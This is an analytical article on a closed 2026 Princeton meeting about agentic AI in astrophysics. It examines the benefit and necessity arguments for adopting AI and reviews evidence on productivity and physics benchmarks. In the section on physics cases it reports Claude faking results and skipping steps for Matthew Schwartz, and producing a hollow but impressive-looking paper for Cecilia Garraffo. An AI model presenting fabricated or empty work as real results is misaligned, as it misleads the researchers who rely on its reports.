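# Competitiveness as a reason for adopting agentic AI: the Institute for Advanced Study meeting described by David Kipping

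## What was said at the meeting and how it is known

In late January 2026, about thirty researchers met behind closed doors at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, to discuss what artificial intelligence (AI) is doing to science. David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, sat in and described the meeting on his podcast a few days later. By Kipping's account, the senior astrophysicist who led the meeting acknowledged the usual worries about AI, including job losses, climate impact and the loss of privacy, but set them aside because the newest tools offered too large an advantage to give up, and researchers who refused them would fall behind those who used them. Competitiveness reasoning here means the view that people must adopt AI despite harms they acknowledge, because those who abstain will lose ground.

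Albert Einstein, Kurt Gödel and Robert Oppenheimer worked at the Institute for Advanced Study. Its magazine, *The Institute Letter* (2026), describes it as a center for theoretical research across the sciences and humanities. The Institute's director, David Nirenberg, said in Town Topics' *Three 2026 Fields Medalists Highlight IAS’ Unique Research Environment* (2026) that scholars there have "nothing to do but think with yourself and think with others".

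Kipping leads Columbia's Cool Worlds Lab, which looks mainly for new planets and moons, and he runs a YouTube channel of the same name. The World Science Festival's short profile *David Kipping* lists deep learning, the neural-network technique behind today's AI, among his research topics. He has used machine learning as a scientist for years but does not develop the systems that the meeting was about.

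Agentic AI systems are built on large language models (LLMs), AI models that are trained on text and write prose, code and mathematics in response to instructions. An agentic system carries out many-step tasks itself, using tools such as files, code, email and the web. In slides for a talk on AI in astronomy, Ciuca (2026) defined an agent as an "LLM with actions" and described a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result and revises. For example, a researcher who has a chatbot write a program copies out the code, runs it, and pastes the error message back into the chat. An agent runs the program itself, reads the error and tries again, perhaps many times, before the researcher looks at anything. It needs access to the researcher's files to do this, so an agent's usefulness depends largely on how much access its user allows.

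### The meeting as Kipping told it

The primary source is Kipping's own recording, episode 30 of the *Cool Worlds Podcast*, "We Need To Talk About AI". MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Cool Worlds Podcast* gives its release date as 1 February 2026 and its length as just under 75 minutes. The fullest written version is *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, an essay on the programmers' site DEV Community that mixes paraphrase with the essayist's own opinions. Even the professor's remarks that appear in quotation marks may not be verbatim, because Kipping recounted them from memory and the essayist then retold his account.

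The closed meeting appears to have taken place on Wednesday 28 January 2026, though this date is inferred rather than recorded. A visitor schedule headed *Speaker* lists a colloquium by Kipping on Tuesday 27 January, and the Institute for Advanced Study lists the joint lunch with Princeton University that followed the talk. The essayist places the closed meeting on the day after the colloquium.

According to *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, a senior professor of astrophysics, whom Kipping deliberately does not name, called the meeting. The professor spoke for about forty minutes, a historian commented over Zoom, and open discussion followed. Some of the people present had built their careers partly on writing difficult software, such as the cosmological simulation codes Enzo, Illustris and Gadget, which run to hundreds of thousands of lines. The historian told them that this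 was a historic moment and someone ought to document it. Others laughed, but Kipping did not.

The lead professor opened by claiming that AI now codes an order of magnitude better than humans, and he spoke of "complete supremacy". Nobody raised a hand to disagree. He then said AI could do roughly 90% of his work, including the analysis and the mathematics, though the figure might be 60% or 99%. The essayist illustrates the point with an example from Kipping's own work. ChatGPT 5.2 solved an integral that Mathematica, the long-established program for symbolic mathematics, had failed to solve, and it showed every substitution. A numerical check confirmed the answer.

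The lead professor had also given agentic systems control of his email, files, servers and calendars. He worked mainly with Claude, Anthropic's model family, and Cursor, a code editor built around LLMs, and kept OpenAI's GPT models as a backup. About a third of the room, some ten people, raised their hands to say they did the same. The essayist does not give the exact question, so some of them may only have let an agent edit a folder of code, which is a much smaller concession than letting it read their correspondence.

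His trust had grown in stages. He began with Cursor because it shows each change to a program as a before-and-after comparison, which let him check every edit. As he came to trust the results, the checking started to feel like friction. He moved to Claude, which divides a job among sub-agents working in parallel and does not display every edit. To verify his results, he would solve a problem in Cursor, cross-check it in Claude and discuss the result with GPT. The essayist objects that models trained on similar material can make the same error, which the cross-check would then miss. Nobody at the meeting seems to have raised this fair objection.

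The lead professor admitted that getting this far had taken enormous amounts of trial and error, including hours of raging at the models in capital letters. He was spending hundreds of dollars a month of his own money on subscriptions. He also used AI to help screen applicants for graduate study, though not to make the decision, and rated the outcome the best of his career. According to the essayist, most people try the tools once, get garbage and give up, while those who persist gain a large advantage. The essayist concludes from this that the real purpose of the meeting was to assemble a group of early adopters. That may be right, but the essay includes no statement of purpose from the person who called the meeting.

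Someone asked about privacy, and whether the lead professor had at least read the terms of service. He answered that he did not care, because the advantage was "so large that the loss of privacy is irrelevant". The discussion then turned to ethical concerns about displaced jobs, energy consumption, climate impact, and the concentration of power among billionaires. He acknowledged them all and gave the same answer. In Kipping's account, he treated the size of the gain as reason enough to use AI, without arguing that the harms would be small.

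The essay raises competition through Kipping's comparison of AI companies to the serpent in Eden, in which a laboratory that refuses the apple will see a competing laboratory eat it and pull ahead. The lead professor's replies, as the essay reports them, appeal to how much he gains rather than to the fear of losing to someone else.

Some of the most pessimistic talk took place over lunch rather than in the meeting. People wondered how investors in AI would get their money back. In one scenario, AI companies would keep prices low until researchers had lost the skills to work without the tools, and then charge thousands of dollars a month. In another, the companies would claim a share of any patent from research done with their models. The essayist calls the patent scenario speculation, and the price scenario is no better supported.

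### How far the accounts can be trusted

Every specific detail about the meeting comes from one witness, Kipping. He recorded his account within days, while his memory was fresh. He wrote in his show notes, which appear in MyPodcastData, that the meeting "shook me so much I felt compelled to make this special episode". That motive calls for some caution, because someone who records for 75 minutes about a meeting that shook him will tend to dwell on the parts that did so and leave out dull or moderate remarks. Kipping also protects the lead professor's identity, so nobody outside the room can easily ask the professor whether the account is fair.

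Kipping is not hostile to AI tools, which makes him a more credible witness. In *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* he says that he would probably not work with a student who refused on principle to use AI, and compares such a refusal to refusing to use the internet. He fears a future in which a machine designs a fusion reactor that no human can understand. He seems to have shared much of the lead professor's view before he arrived. By the essayist's account, hearing people voice these opinions aloud shocked him more than the opinions themselves.

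Kipping discussed the meeting again in April 2026 on Mayim Bialik's podcast. In the machine transcript, StationLM's *Part Two* (2026), he recalls that the researchers at Princeton "were all basically singing praises" of the coding tools and thought AI coded better than they did. He describes them as very reputable developers of astrophysics simulations. The claims about coding and who attended therefore rest on Kipping's own words as well as on the essay. He did not repeat the remarks about privacy or ethics in the interview, so the written evidence for those is thinner.

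The meeting also prompted Kipping to try Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He was less enthusiastic than the lead professor, saying it was "not such a question of it being better, but just way faster". He estimated that work that might have taken two solid days took about four hours, including the time spent finding and fixing the agent's mistakes.

The April interview can be used to check the essayist's account. In both, Kipping compares the roughly $100,000 a year that a doctoral student costs with the $20 a month of an AI subscription, and presents the comparison as a temptation that he does not endorse. The accounts differ on how much he already used AI. In the essay, he lists many uses in his work, including proofreading, debugging, literature searches, video production, and "vibe coding", which means letting a model write software from plain-language requests. In StationLM's transcript,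 he says that he was not using AI very much until about a month before the interview, and mentions proofreading and rewording with ChatGPT. He may have been playing down his habits for a general audience, or the essayist may have presented a few examples as routine.

The essay also has simpler faults. Its last line dates the episode to 2025, a year too early. The essayist writes that Kipping dropped by out of habit and stumbled into the meeting, but Kipping wrote in his show notes that he had spent the week visiting the Institute. One long passage covers matters that, as the essayist states, nobody raised at the meeting. A careful reader can usually, but not always, separate the reporting from the commentary. The essayist puts the reply on privacy in quotation marks but not the reply on ethics, which is introduced with the words "quite literally".

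*The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* presents the 90% estimate as one professor's guess about his own intellectual work, but Decrypt, a news site that also quotes from the episode, reports it as something "the scientists" acknowledged. The hedge on the estimate matters as much as who made it, because small changes in the AI's share can greatly change the speedup. If AI does a fraction *f* of a job instantly, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. That is two and a half times as fast at 60%, ten times at 90%, and a hundred times at 99%. These are ceilings, because the AI's share does take some time and someone has to check it. The range runs from a useful assistant to a near-total replacement, so it is an impression rather than a measurement, and the essay gives no figure from anyone else at the meeting.

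"Ethics be damned" needs similar care because it is the phrase people are most likely to repeat from the episode. Kipping used it to describe the mood of the room, and the essayist does not attribute it to any participant. The lead professor reportedly said that he did not care because the advantage was too great, which is blunt, but it was one man's answer to a question from the floor.

In *The Last Astronomers*, a June feature for the journal *Science*, the journalist Sokol (2026) reported that major institutions, including the Institute for Advanced Study, had "rushed to hold meetings" on LLMs and AI agents in science. Sokol did not give dates for the Institute's meetings or describe what anyone said at them. So there is good independent evidence that the Institute held meetings of this kind and that Kipping was in Princeton that week, but no independent evidence of the remarks themselves.

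Neither the Institute nor any participant besides Kipping appears to have publicly described the meeting. The opening article in the Institute for Advanced Study's magazine for spring and summer 2026 covers events from January to April without mentioning it, but such an article would be unlikely to include a small closed discussion, so the omission means little. The Flatiron Institute, a privately funded research center where astrophysicists were arguing about the same tools, was also reluctant to discuss the subject publicly. When Sokol asked to visit, its communications staff refused after weeks of emails, explaining that the internal politics around AI had become too fraught.

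The claim that the room was unanimous is the weakest part of the story. The essayist emphasizes that people nodded, that nobody raised a hand against the claim about coding, and that the room "concurred" on ethics. Yet by the same account, only about a third of those present raised a hand when the subject was access to their digital lives. Silence after a senior colleague's talk is also poor evidence of agreement. Sokol sat in on a loud and divided discussion of AI at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Rafael Martínez-Galarza, deputy director of the center's AI group, was one of the more skeptical voices. The next day, Martínez-Galarza said he could turn a lot of what he discusses with students into a prompt and get the results much faster, but he had not wanted to say so in front of students. At Princeton, where a senior professor was making the case for AI, people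 who held back were more likely to be keeping doubts to themselves.

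## The argument from competitiveness, step by step

Much of the reasoning that Kipping described depends on the word "advantage", which has two meanings. An absolute advantage, such as finding a correct result sooner, keeps its value when everyone has it. A positional advantage is a lead over other people, and it disappears once they catch up. The lead professor could have meant either when he called the advantage of agentic AI too great to give up. The accounts of the meeting therefore mix two arguments, one about what a researcher gains by using AI and another about what happens to a researcher who abstains while others use it.

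### The benefit argument

The lead professor's replies about privacy and ethics suggest a benefit argument: adopt AI, because the gain to the user outweighs the harms. Written out in full, it looks like this:

1. Agentic AI gives a researcher who uses it a very large gain.
2. Using it contributes to harms, including lost privacy, lost jobs, climate impact and the concentration of power.
3. The gain outweighs the harms.
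4. A researcher should use any tool whose gain outweighs its harms. *(Unstated.)*
5. Therefore, the researcher should adopt agentic AI.

According to *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, the lead professor asserted the first premise and accepted the second. He came close to stating the third for privacy, whose loss he called irrelevant beside the advantage, but he was vaguer about the other harms. Nobody in the essay states the fourth, which leaves out who gets the gain and who bears the harm. A professor who trades his privacy for convenience gets most of the gain and bears most of the harm himself, although his inbox also contains other people's letters. Job losses and climate impact are negative externalities, meaning harms from someone's choice that fall on other people. A professor who says that his advantage outweighs them is comparing his own gain with strangers' losses.

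The argument is stronger if the gain also benefits other people. Cecilia Garraffo, who heads the AI group at the Center for Astrophysics, made such an argument to Sokol. She said that she loves "to chase the truth", and that if tools exist that lead to truths like general relativity faster and better, astronomers should use them. She did not mention rivals. A theory found sooner is an absolute advantage, because everyone who reads it shares in it. But Garraffo said that ideally AI would stop improving once it could solve very hard, well-defined problems, while people still chose the questions and made sense of the answers, and that after that point "we have to press the brakes".

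Even this version is easier to resist in astrophysics than in medicine. As Sokol points out, understanding the night sky promises few economic applications and saves few lives, so the world loses little if a result arrives late. David Hogg, an astrophysicist at New York University, lists the lack of clinical value among the basic facts about the field in *Why do we do astrophysics?* (2026). Hogg thinks that people go into astrophysics because they want to do it, rather than to learn the answers. If he is right, a tool that does the research and supplies the answers removes part of what made the work worthwhile. Martínez-Galarza similarly asked "But do I want that?" about the faster results he could get by turning discussions with students into prompts. He accepts that AI is faster, but he is not sure that the speed is a gain.

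### The necessity argument

The necessity argument is that researchers must adopt AI because their rivals will, and abstaining means losing to them. It needs more premises:

1. AI gives those who use it a large advantage over those who do not.
2. Rivals will use it. *(Unstated.)*
3. A researcher who abstains will fall behind them.
4. Falling behind is unacceptable. *(Unstated.)*
5. Abstaining would not prevent the harms. *(Unstated.)*
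6. Therefore, the researcher should adopt AI.

The lead professor's claims about the size of the gain support the first premise. The third premise comes from Kipping's image of the serpent and the apple, which illustrates what happens if a rival laboratory adopts agentic AI but is not evidence that one will. The show of hands at the meeting is the closest thing to such evidence. The essayist takes the meeting's message to be "embrace this" and calls the situation an arms race, but does not attribute either remark to a speaker. The participants may well have agreed that they needed to stay competitive, but the essayist does not quote any of them saying so.

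The third premise also depends on how astronomy rewards people. Sokol explains that the field treats fast publication and many citations as signs of a good scientist, a judgment that determines who gets the resources to do research. The essayist expects heavy users of AI to publish three or four papers a year instead of one. By that measure, an astronomer who writes one careful paper a year falls behind a rival who writes four, whether or not the four are good.

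The moral part of the argument depends on the two premises about falling behind and preventing harm. If "unacceptable" means that no harm to others could justify falling behind, the conclusion follows without the fifth premise, but few people would defend that view about a career in astronomy. If it means only that falling behind is a serious loss, the researcher still has to compare that loss with the harms, unless abstaining would do nothing to reduce them. The fifth premise supplies this exception with a form of the replaceability argument, the claim that an act is permissible because someone else would do it anyway.

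One can accept the premises about rivals and draw the opposite conclusion. Roberto Trotta (2026), in *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*, quotes a colleague who could now do in a day what used to take three months. Trotta, a cosmologist at the research institute SISSA and at Imperial College London, warns that students, scientists and institutions "might all feel trapped in an AI arms race". He treats this as a reason for scientists and humanists to debate how far AI should go in research, because he thinks uncritical adoption will undermine academia's purpose of advancing knowledge for humans. People who feel trapped in a race have a reason to keep competing, but also a reason to want rules that slow everyone down. The necessity argument leads only to adoption because it is about a single researcher choosing alone.

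### Where the two arguments separate

An astronomer with a permanent post and secure funding, working on a problem that nobody else is studying, would have no rivals, so the necessity argument would give her no reason to use AI. She might still use it to get her answer sooner. A postdoctoral researcher might find that AI made his papers no better and that he learned less from writing them. His only reason to use it would then be the necessity argument, which would apply to him in full because his next employer will count his papers.

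Rodrigo Córdova Rosado, a postdoctoral researcher whom Sokol interviewed at the Center for Astrophysics, is fairly close to the second case. He called AI a wave and said, "If you do not surf it, it feels like you're gonna get drowned by ..." He also feared that if astrophysicists lost their skills, or never built them, science would disappear within 50 years "because nobody will know how to do anything". He does benefit from the tools, and used Claude to draft a textbook on general relativity in about two hours. But his reason for using them would hold even if he got nothing from them. A person can accept the necessity argument and still think everyone would be better off if nobody had these tools.

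The lead professor is probably closer to the astronomer without rivals, since the essayist describes tenured professors as relatively safe. That would explain why he reportedly talked about gains while the postdoctoral researcher talked about drowning, although two people are too few to show a pattern.

The benefit argument fails if the tools are less useful or more harmful than early adopters believe. The necessity argument could still hold even if both were true. It would fail only if rivals held back from using the tools, or if employers rewarded something other than the output. Neither change would affect Garraffo's argument, because she would still want the truth sooner.

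Suppose AI gives researchers a positional advantage rather than an absolute one, so that it only helps them get ahead of one another. The benefit would disappear once every group had AI, but a group that gave it up alone would still fall behind. The necessity argument would therefore still apply after the benefit was gone.

### What "set aside" could mean

Kipping says that people at the meeting acknowledged the concerns about AI and then set them aside. A person can set a concern aside in at least four ways. They can deny that the harm is real or that AI causes it, judge the harm smaller than the gain, accept that it matters but leave it for later, or admit it but give it no part in the decision.

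One way to tell these apart is to ask what would change the person's mind about, for example, climate impact. Someone who denies it should reconsider when they see figures for AI's emissions. Someone who has weighed it should reconsider if the emissions turn out to be ten times what they assumed. Someone who has postponed it should be able to say when, or after what event, they will come back to it. No figure will make a difference to someone who has declined to weigh it.

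The lead professor reportedly acknowledged every one of the concerns. Nobody in *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* suggests returning to them later, so there is no evidence that he was postponing them. It is harder to tell whether he weighed them. "So large that" and "too great" imply a comparison, which doesn't always require measurement but does require at least a rough idea of both sides. The lead professor estimated how much of his work AI could do, but the essay contains no estimate from him of any harm. He also brushed off the question about the terms of service, an obvious place to find out how much privacy he was giving up.

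Declining to weigh the harms therefore fits the account best, because a harm that someone has weighed and found smaller is still relevant. But this reading depends on the exact wording of a secondhand account, and "outweighed" could easily have become "irrelevant" in the retelling. People also say "I don't care" when they have thought about something and made up their minds.

The benefit argument claims that the gain outweighs the harms. If the lead professor did decline to weigh the harms, he was not quite making that argument and would need a different premise, such as that these harms are not a researcher's business when choosing tools. The essayist comes close to this premise by remarking that people whose job is to maximize scientific output will optimize for output, which may explain the attitude without justifying it. A researcher who believed the necessity argument, by contrast, could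 care a great deal about jobs and the climate and still adopt AI, with regret. "I don't care" would be an odd thing for that person to say, which is another reason to think that the lead professor had his own gain in mind.

### Some use and full delegation

Both arguments end with the advice to adopt AI, but a researcher who follows it still has to decide which tasks to hand over, which files an agent may open, how carefully to check its work and what to tell readers. The essayist contrasts using AI for proofreading with giving it root access, the unrestricted control that an administrator has over a computer. A reason to do the first is not necessarily a reason to do the second. An agent can write and test simulation code inside one folder without access to its user's email. If most of the gain comes from the code, giving the agent access to email needs a separate justification.

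The same goes for the tasks that Sokol found astrophysicists giving to agents, which include writing code and doing a first read of their peers' proposals. The code is usually the researcher's own, but a proposal contains a colleague's unpublished ideas. Limiting an agent's access reduces only some of the harms. Keeping it out of the inbox prevents much of the loss of privacy, but the agent uses just as much electricity to write the code, and a student who might have written it still loses the work.

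The necessity argument justifies full delegation only if rivals delegate everything and pull ahead of people who delegate less. At Princeton, about two-thirds of the room did not raise a hand, so a researcher who used AI only for code might not have been unusual. Delegating more can also backfire. Sokol describes a 20-year-old in Chennai, India, who built an automated system that conceived, carried out and wrote up a study of a distant source of radio signals. By the builder's account, a journal of the American Astronomical Society accepted the paper, then rejected it because the submission had not disclosed how AI was involved. Researchers can also work much faster with AI while still checking it closely, as the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz did when he supervised Claude and caught its many fabrications.

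The lead professor gradually stopped checking every change, which is the best reason to think that limited use of AI leads to full delegation. The essayist generalizes from this, arguing that people produce more when they stop checking, so competition favors those who stop. If so, limited use may not last. But the essayist does not compare the professor's output before and after he stopped, and the professor would be unlikely to notice errors he was no longer looking for.

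Several researchers have taken positions between no use and full delegation. David Hogg argues against both "let-them-cook", which would leave the work to the models, and "ban-and-punish", though he admits that good moderate policies will be hard to develop. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), which the astrophysicist David Spergel co-wrote, predicts that teams of agents may become "AI scientists", but calls for institutions redesigned around verification and accountability.

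Natalie Hogg, a cosmologist at the University of Cambridge, argues in *Agentic research is oxymoronic* (2026) that agentic use does away with human interpretation of results and will lead to distrust of the scientific literature. Her objection is specific to agents, so someone could agree with her and still ask a chatbot about an error message. In advice published by the University of Oxford (2026), the researcher Heloise Stevance acknowledges the pressure to use the newest and most advanced tool, but recommends the simplest one that works. By that rule, an astronomer who needs a plotting script has no reason to use an agent with access to her calendar.

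## How large the advantage from AI is

The benefit argument and the necessity argument both start from the claim that AI gives its users a very large advantage. Whether it does depends on what kind of gain is meant. An astronomer who hands her plotting scripts to an agent might save a day a week. She might use the time to write one more paper a year, and the extra paper might help her get a permanent job. All of this could happen without anyone learning more about the universe. Time saved, papers produced, career reward and knowledge gained don't always increase together, and most studies of AI in science measure only one or two of them.

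### Time saved

Most of the evidence on how much time AI saves comes from asking scientists. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of almost seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research. Most of the research team works for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI. The study also classified 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, which show what scientists use AI for but don't measure how much they gain from it.

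Saving seven hours a week is a lot, but it is far below the lead professor's estimate. A scientist who works 45 hours a week with AI, and would need 52 to do the same work without it, is about 1.16 times as fast. If AI did 90% of the work, the scientist could be at most ten times as fast.

Saving time at one stage of research can also mean waiting longer at the next. About 41% of the scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. They also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery is still limited by tasks that AI may not yet do very well. Laboratory experiments are the obvious example, and Hall emphasizes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps much less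 with them. Although AI cannot make a telescope collect light faster, astrophysicists mostly do data analysis and mathematics, so they may gain more than the average scientist in the survey.

OpenAI's own study gives a higher figure. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, surveyed 251 academic scientists enrolled in a program that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT. The scientists estimated that the same work at the same quality would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. Separately, the study used software to sort more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists in the program by research activity, and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. All three authors have ties to OpenAI, Liao as a paid contractor. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) points out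 that the study did not compare participants with a group working without the tools.

The advantage varies widely between tasks. According to 凤凰网's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the scientists thought writing research software would take 2.83 times as long without AI, but research administration only 1.35 times as long. A large speedup on one task can still save only a small part of the week. For example, someone who spends a fifth of the week coding, and codes 2.83 times as fast, saves about 13% of the week. The most common complaint, from 45.4% of respondents, was the time spent checking and correcting the output.

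In the study, 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. Their answers are forecasts that nobody can check yet. OpenAI asked them to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and to guess how long it would take with AI. About half said four to seven years.

One group reported a gain of about a sixth and the other a near doubling, but they answered different questions, one about hours in a week and the other about how long the same work would have taken. The participants also differed, since OpenAI's had signed up for an AI program and received the company's expensive Pro subscription through the pilot. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese science newspaper's summary of *Nature*'s coverage, reports that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted their estimates. Glynn said that people are bad at judging their own productivity,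 and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it.

OpenAI could have produced much better evidence. It said in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) that it had more than 13,000 first-wave applications and would choose the first 10,000 researchers by lottery among eligible applicants. Since everyone in such a lottery wants the tools and chance decides who gets them, comparing the winners' work with the losers' a year later would show the effect of access itself. The losers could still buy their own subscriptions, which would make the effect harder to measure. For the next round, OpenAI has replaced the lottery with first come, first served, which again favors the keenest applicants. OpenAI lists the Institute for Advanced Study among the institutions whose researchers already had access when the program began in July, so they did not have to wait for the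 lottery.

### Papers, citations and careers

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024; final version in *Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers came from research that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

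Those are the outsized advantages that the lead professor talked about, but the study provides little evidence about the tools he uses. The papers it covers go back decades, and for most of that time "AI" meant machine learning, such as a neural network that sorts images of galaxies. Kipping has long used deep learning, so he could count as an AI user in this study even if he had never used Claude Code. A colleague who used Claude only to debug a program probably would not count.

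The study found the opposite effect on measures that come closer to collective knowledge. AI use shrank the range of topics that scientists studied by 4.63% and reduced their engagement with one another's work by 22%. One explanation is that AI methods work best where data are plentiful, so scientists who use them concentrate on the same data-rich problems.

Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, studied tools closer to those discussed at Princeton. They searched about two million preprints (papers posted online before journal publication) for signs of LLM-written text, then compared how many papers authors posted before and after those signs first appeared. Output rose by about a third on the main server for physics and mathematics, and by more than half on the servers for biology and social science. The gains were largest for authors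 with Asian names, which suggests that LLMs were mostly helping people write in a second language. The sample ends in mid-2024, before scientists had useful coding agents.

In the same study, more complex prose went with a better chance of journal publication in papers without signs of LLM use, but a worse chance in papers with them. Some of the extra papers were therefore probably weaker than they looked, so the one-third increase in papers does not mean that knowledge grew by as much.

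Neither study can fully separate the effect of AI from differences between the researchers who use it and those who don't. More able or ambitious researchers may adopt new tools first, and they would have published more anyway. Suppose ambitious scientists write six papers a year and everyone else writes two. If all the ambitious ones adopt AI, nobody else does, and it has no effect on their output, AI users will still publish three times as many papers as non-users, about the ratio that Hao and colleagues found. Scientists with large grants and many students are also more likely to use AI, and they publish more for other reasons.

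Comparing each author with their own past, as Kusumegi and colleagues did, removes constant differences in talent but not differences in timing. A postdoctoral researcher about to apply for jobs may start using an LLM and finishing old papers in the same month, for the same reason. Someone who posts many papers also gives the detector more chances to find machine-written text, so the detector will tend to date adoption to a productive period.

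Selection also affected the stories told at Princeton. The early adopters who had persisted where most people gave up probably included those whose work suited the tools best, so their gains are weak evidence of what an astronomer starting now should expect.

Counting all the papers in a field avoids part of this problem, because it does not matter which researchers adopted AI. *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that submissions in high-energy theory, the branch of physics that includes string theory, rose by about 30% in 2026, after 20 years in which annual growth never exceeded 8%. It is hard to think of a cause other than AI. The rise is much smaller than the threefold or fourfold increase that the essayist on DEV Community expected from heavy users, perhaps because most physicists are not heavy users yet.

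The numbers in astronomy are less exact. Ethan Vishniac, editor-in-chief of the American Astronomical Society's journals, told Sokol that submissions had surged since LLMs became popular. The increase from established astronomers had mostly leveled off by the spring of 2026, while submissions from outside the known community kept growing. A tenfold gain in established astronomers' output, if there was one, did not show up in submissions to these journals.

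### Cases from physics and astronomy

Individual cases can show what the averages leave out, including how much work a person has to do to get a usable result. Matthew Schwartz's is the best documented. In December 2025 he set out to write a theoretical physics paper with Claude Opus 4.5, guiding it as he would a second-year graduate student. *The 'atomic bomb' of AI-driven science* (Pattison, 2026) reports that every frontier model he tried failed at first. Claude repeatedly faked results, skipped steps and left out its own earlier work, and he kept sending it back for corrections. He did his own calculations in parallel without showing them to Claude, so that he could check its answers independently.

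The paper took two weeks, 110 drafts and more than 50 hours of Schwartz's supervision. Pattison also counts more than 51,000 messages. Schwartz cannot have typed most of them, since that is about a thousand for every hour of supervision, so the count presumably includes messages the agent produced as it worked.

Estimates of how long the paper would have taken without AI vary widely. Pattison gives three to five months for Schwartz and up to two years for a graduate student. Sokol reports Schwartz's claim that such a paper would normally take a year. Sokol does not say who would take a year, but the estimates are consistent if it is a fairly quick student. Finishing in two weeks is between six and eleven times as fast as Schwartz working alone, 26 times as fast as taking a year, and 52 times as fast as a student who needs two years.

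How much Schwartz saved also depends on the comparison. A professor who meets a student for an hour a week over a year spends about 50 hours on supervision, roughly what Schwartz spent on Claude. He may therefore have saved none of his own time compared with handing the project to a student, though he had the paper some fifty weeks earlier. Doing the project himself would have taken him months more work.

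Schwartz could catch the fabrications because he chose a problem he could have solved himself. A researcher who could not do the calculation would have lacked that check. Schwartz said the paper mattered for its method, not its physics. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI saved an expert time, but weak evidence that it added to knowledge.

Alyssa Goodman's case is better evidence that AI can add to knowledge. Goodman, an astronomer at the Center for Astrophysics, wanted to measure how the spiral arms of a distant galaxy move. The spin and geometry of our own Galaxy had left other patterns in her data, and her group had tried for years to separate them from the motion of the arms. ChatGPT solved the problem in a few minutes. She told Sokol that the result was the best map of spiral-arm motion ever made "by a factor of 100", and her group planned several papers on it.

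If the map holds up, it gives astronomers an absolute advantage. Goodman had years of experience with the data, which would have helped her ask the question well and recognize a good answer. But she described the map before her group had written the papers, so her estimate of the improvement had received little outside scrutiny.

Cecilia Garraffo had the opposite experience with a harder problem. Physicists know that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is incomplete. Garraffo wanted an exact description of spacetime around a rotating black hole in an alternative theory, Einstein-Gauss-Bonnet gravity. She had trained a neural network to approximate the solution numerically, but the network could not turn its approximation into a formula. A formula would have given physicists a method to try on other alternatives to general relativity.

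Garraffo gave the problem to the best public versions of Claude and ChatGPT. "The models I tried failed miserably," she told Sokol. Claude wrote that it could find something interesting and produced an impressive-looking paper that, on a careful reading, only restated existing ideas in a convoluted way. A crude count of output would include this paper, even though Garraffo had to do the work of reading it and got nothing from it.

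Garraffo's problem was well posed, but nobody knew the answer. Schwartz could check each draft against his own calculations, and Goodman could see whether the unwanted patterns were gone. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and AI companies have since replaced the models used in all of them.

### What changed after the meeting

In an October 2025 test, AI agents tried to reproduce published astrophysics papers, and the best scored below 20%, as Trotta noted two weeks after the meeting. That score is now out of date. A skeptic at Princeton could have cited it, but even then it did not refute the lead professor, because the agents in the test worked without human guidance, while the professor was steering the models and checking one against another.

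By the autumn of 2026, models were reproducing much harder work. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a Turkish physicist who reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours. The original had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculation by hand. The model may have seen the thesis or related papers in training, so this doesn't show that it could have done the work before he did.

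Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, designed a test to rule that out. In the spring he had given a frontier model a problem that he had solved but never published. It got the answer wrong but did better than he expected. He and his colleagues then asked other physicists for similar unpublished results, and *TheoPhysEval* (Raju 2026) describes the resulting 50 problems. A world expert would typically need about a day to solve one, and a physicist from a neighboring specialty much longer. In one example, reprinted in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok 2026), the solver must produce a model of a one-dimensional quantum system with two adjustable parameters, then find a number that characterizes the system at a special critical point, and finally determine what happens when that point becomes unstable.

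In September, Raju presented preliminary results in which leading models solved about 60% of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90% of the full set. Raju's team then gave Astra the human solutions to the problems it had apparently got wrong and prompted it to find its mistakes. Astra identified mistakes in the human solutions instead, correctly in all but one case. This brought its score to 49 out of 50, at an average cost of under $3 a problem. The rise from nearly 90% to 98% therefore came from correcting the answer key, and some of the earlier gain may reflect changes in the set of problems.

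Faulty answer keys had made models look weaker on other physics tests too. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts review problems that models had supposedly failed, and found that most of the failures were errors in the grading, the reference solutions or the questions. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Skeptics who relied on the first figure were therefore underestimating the tools physicists already had.

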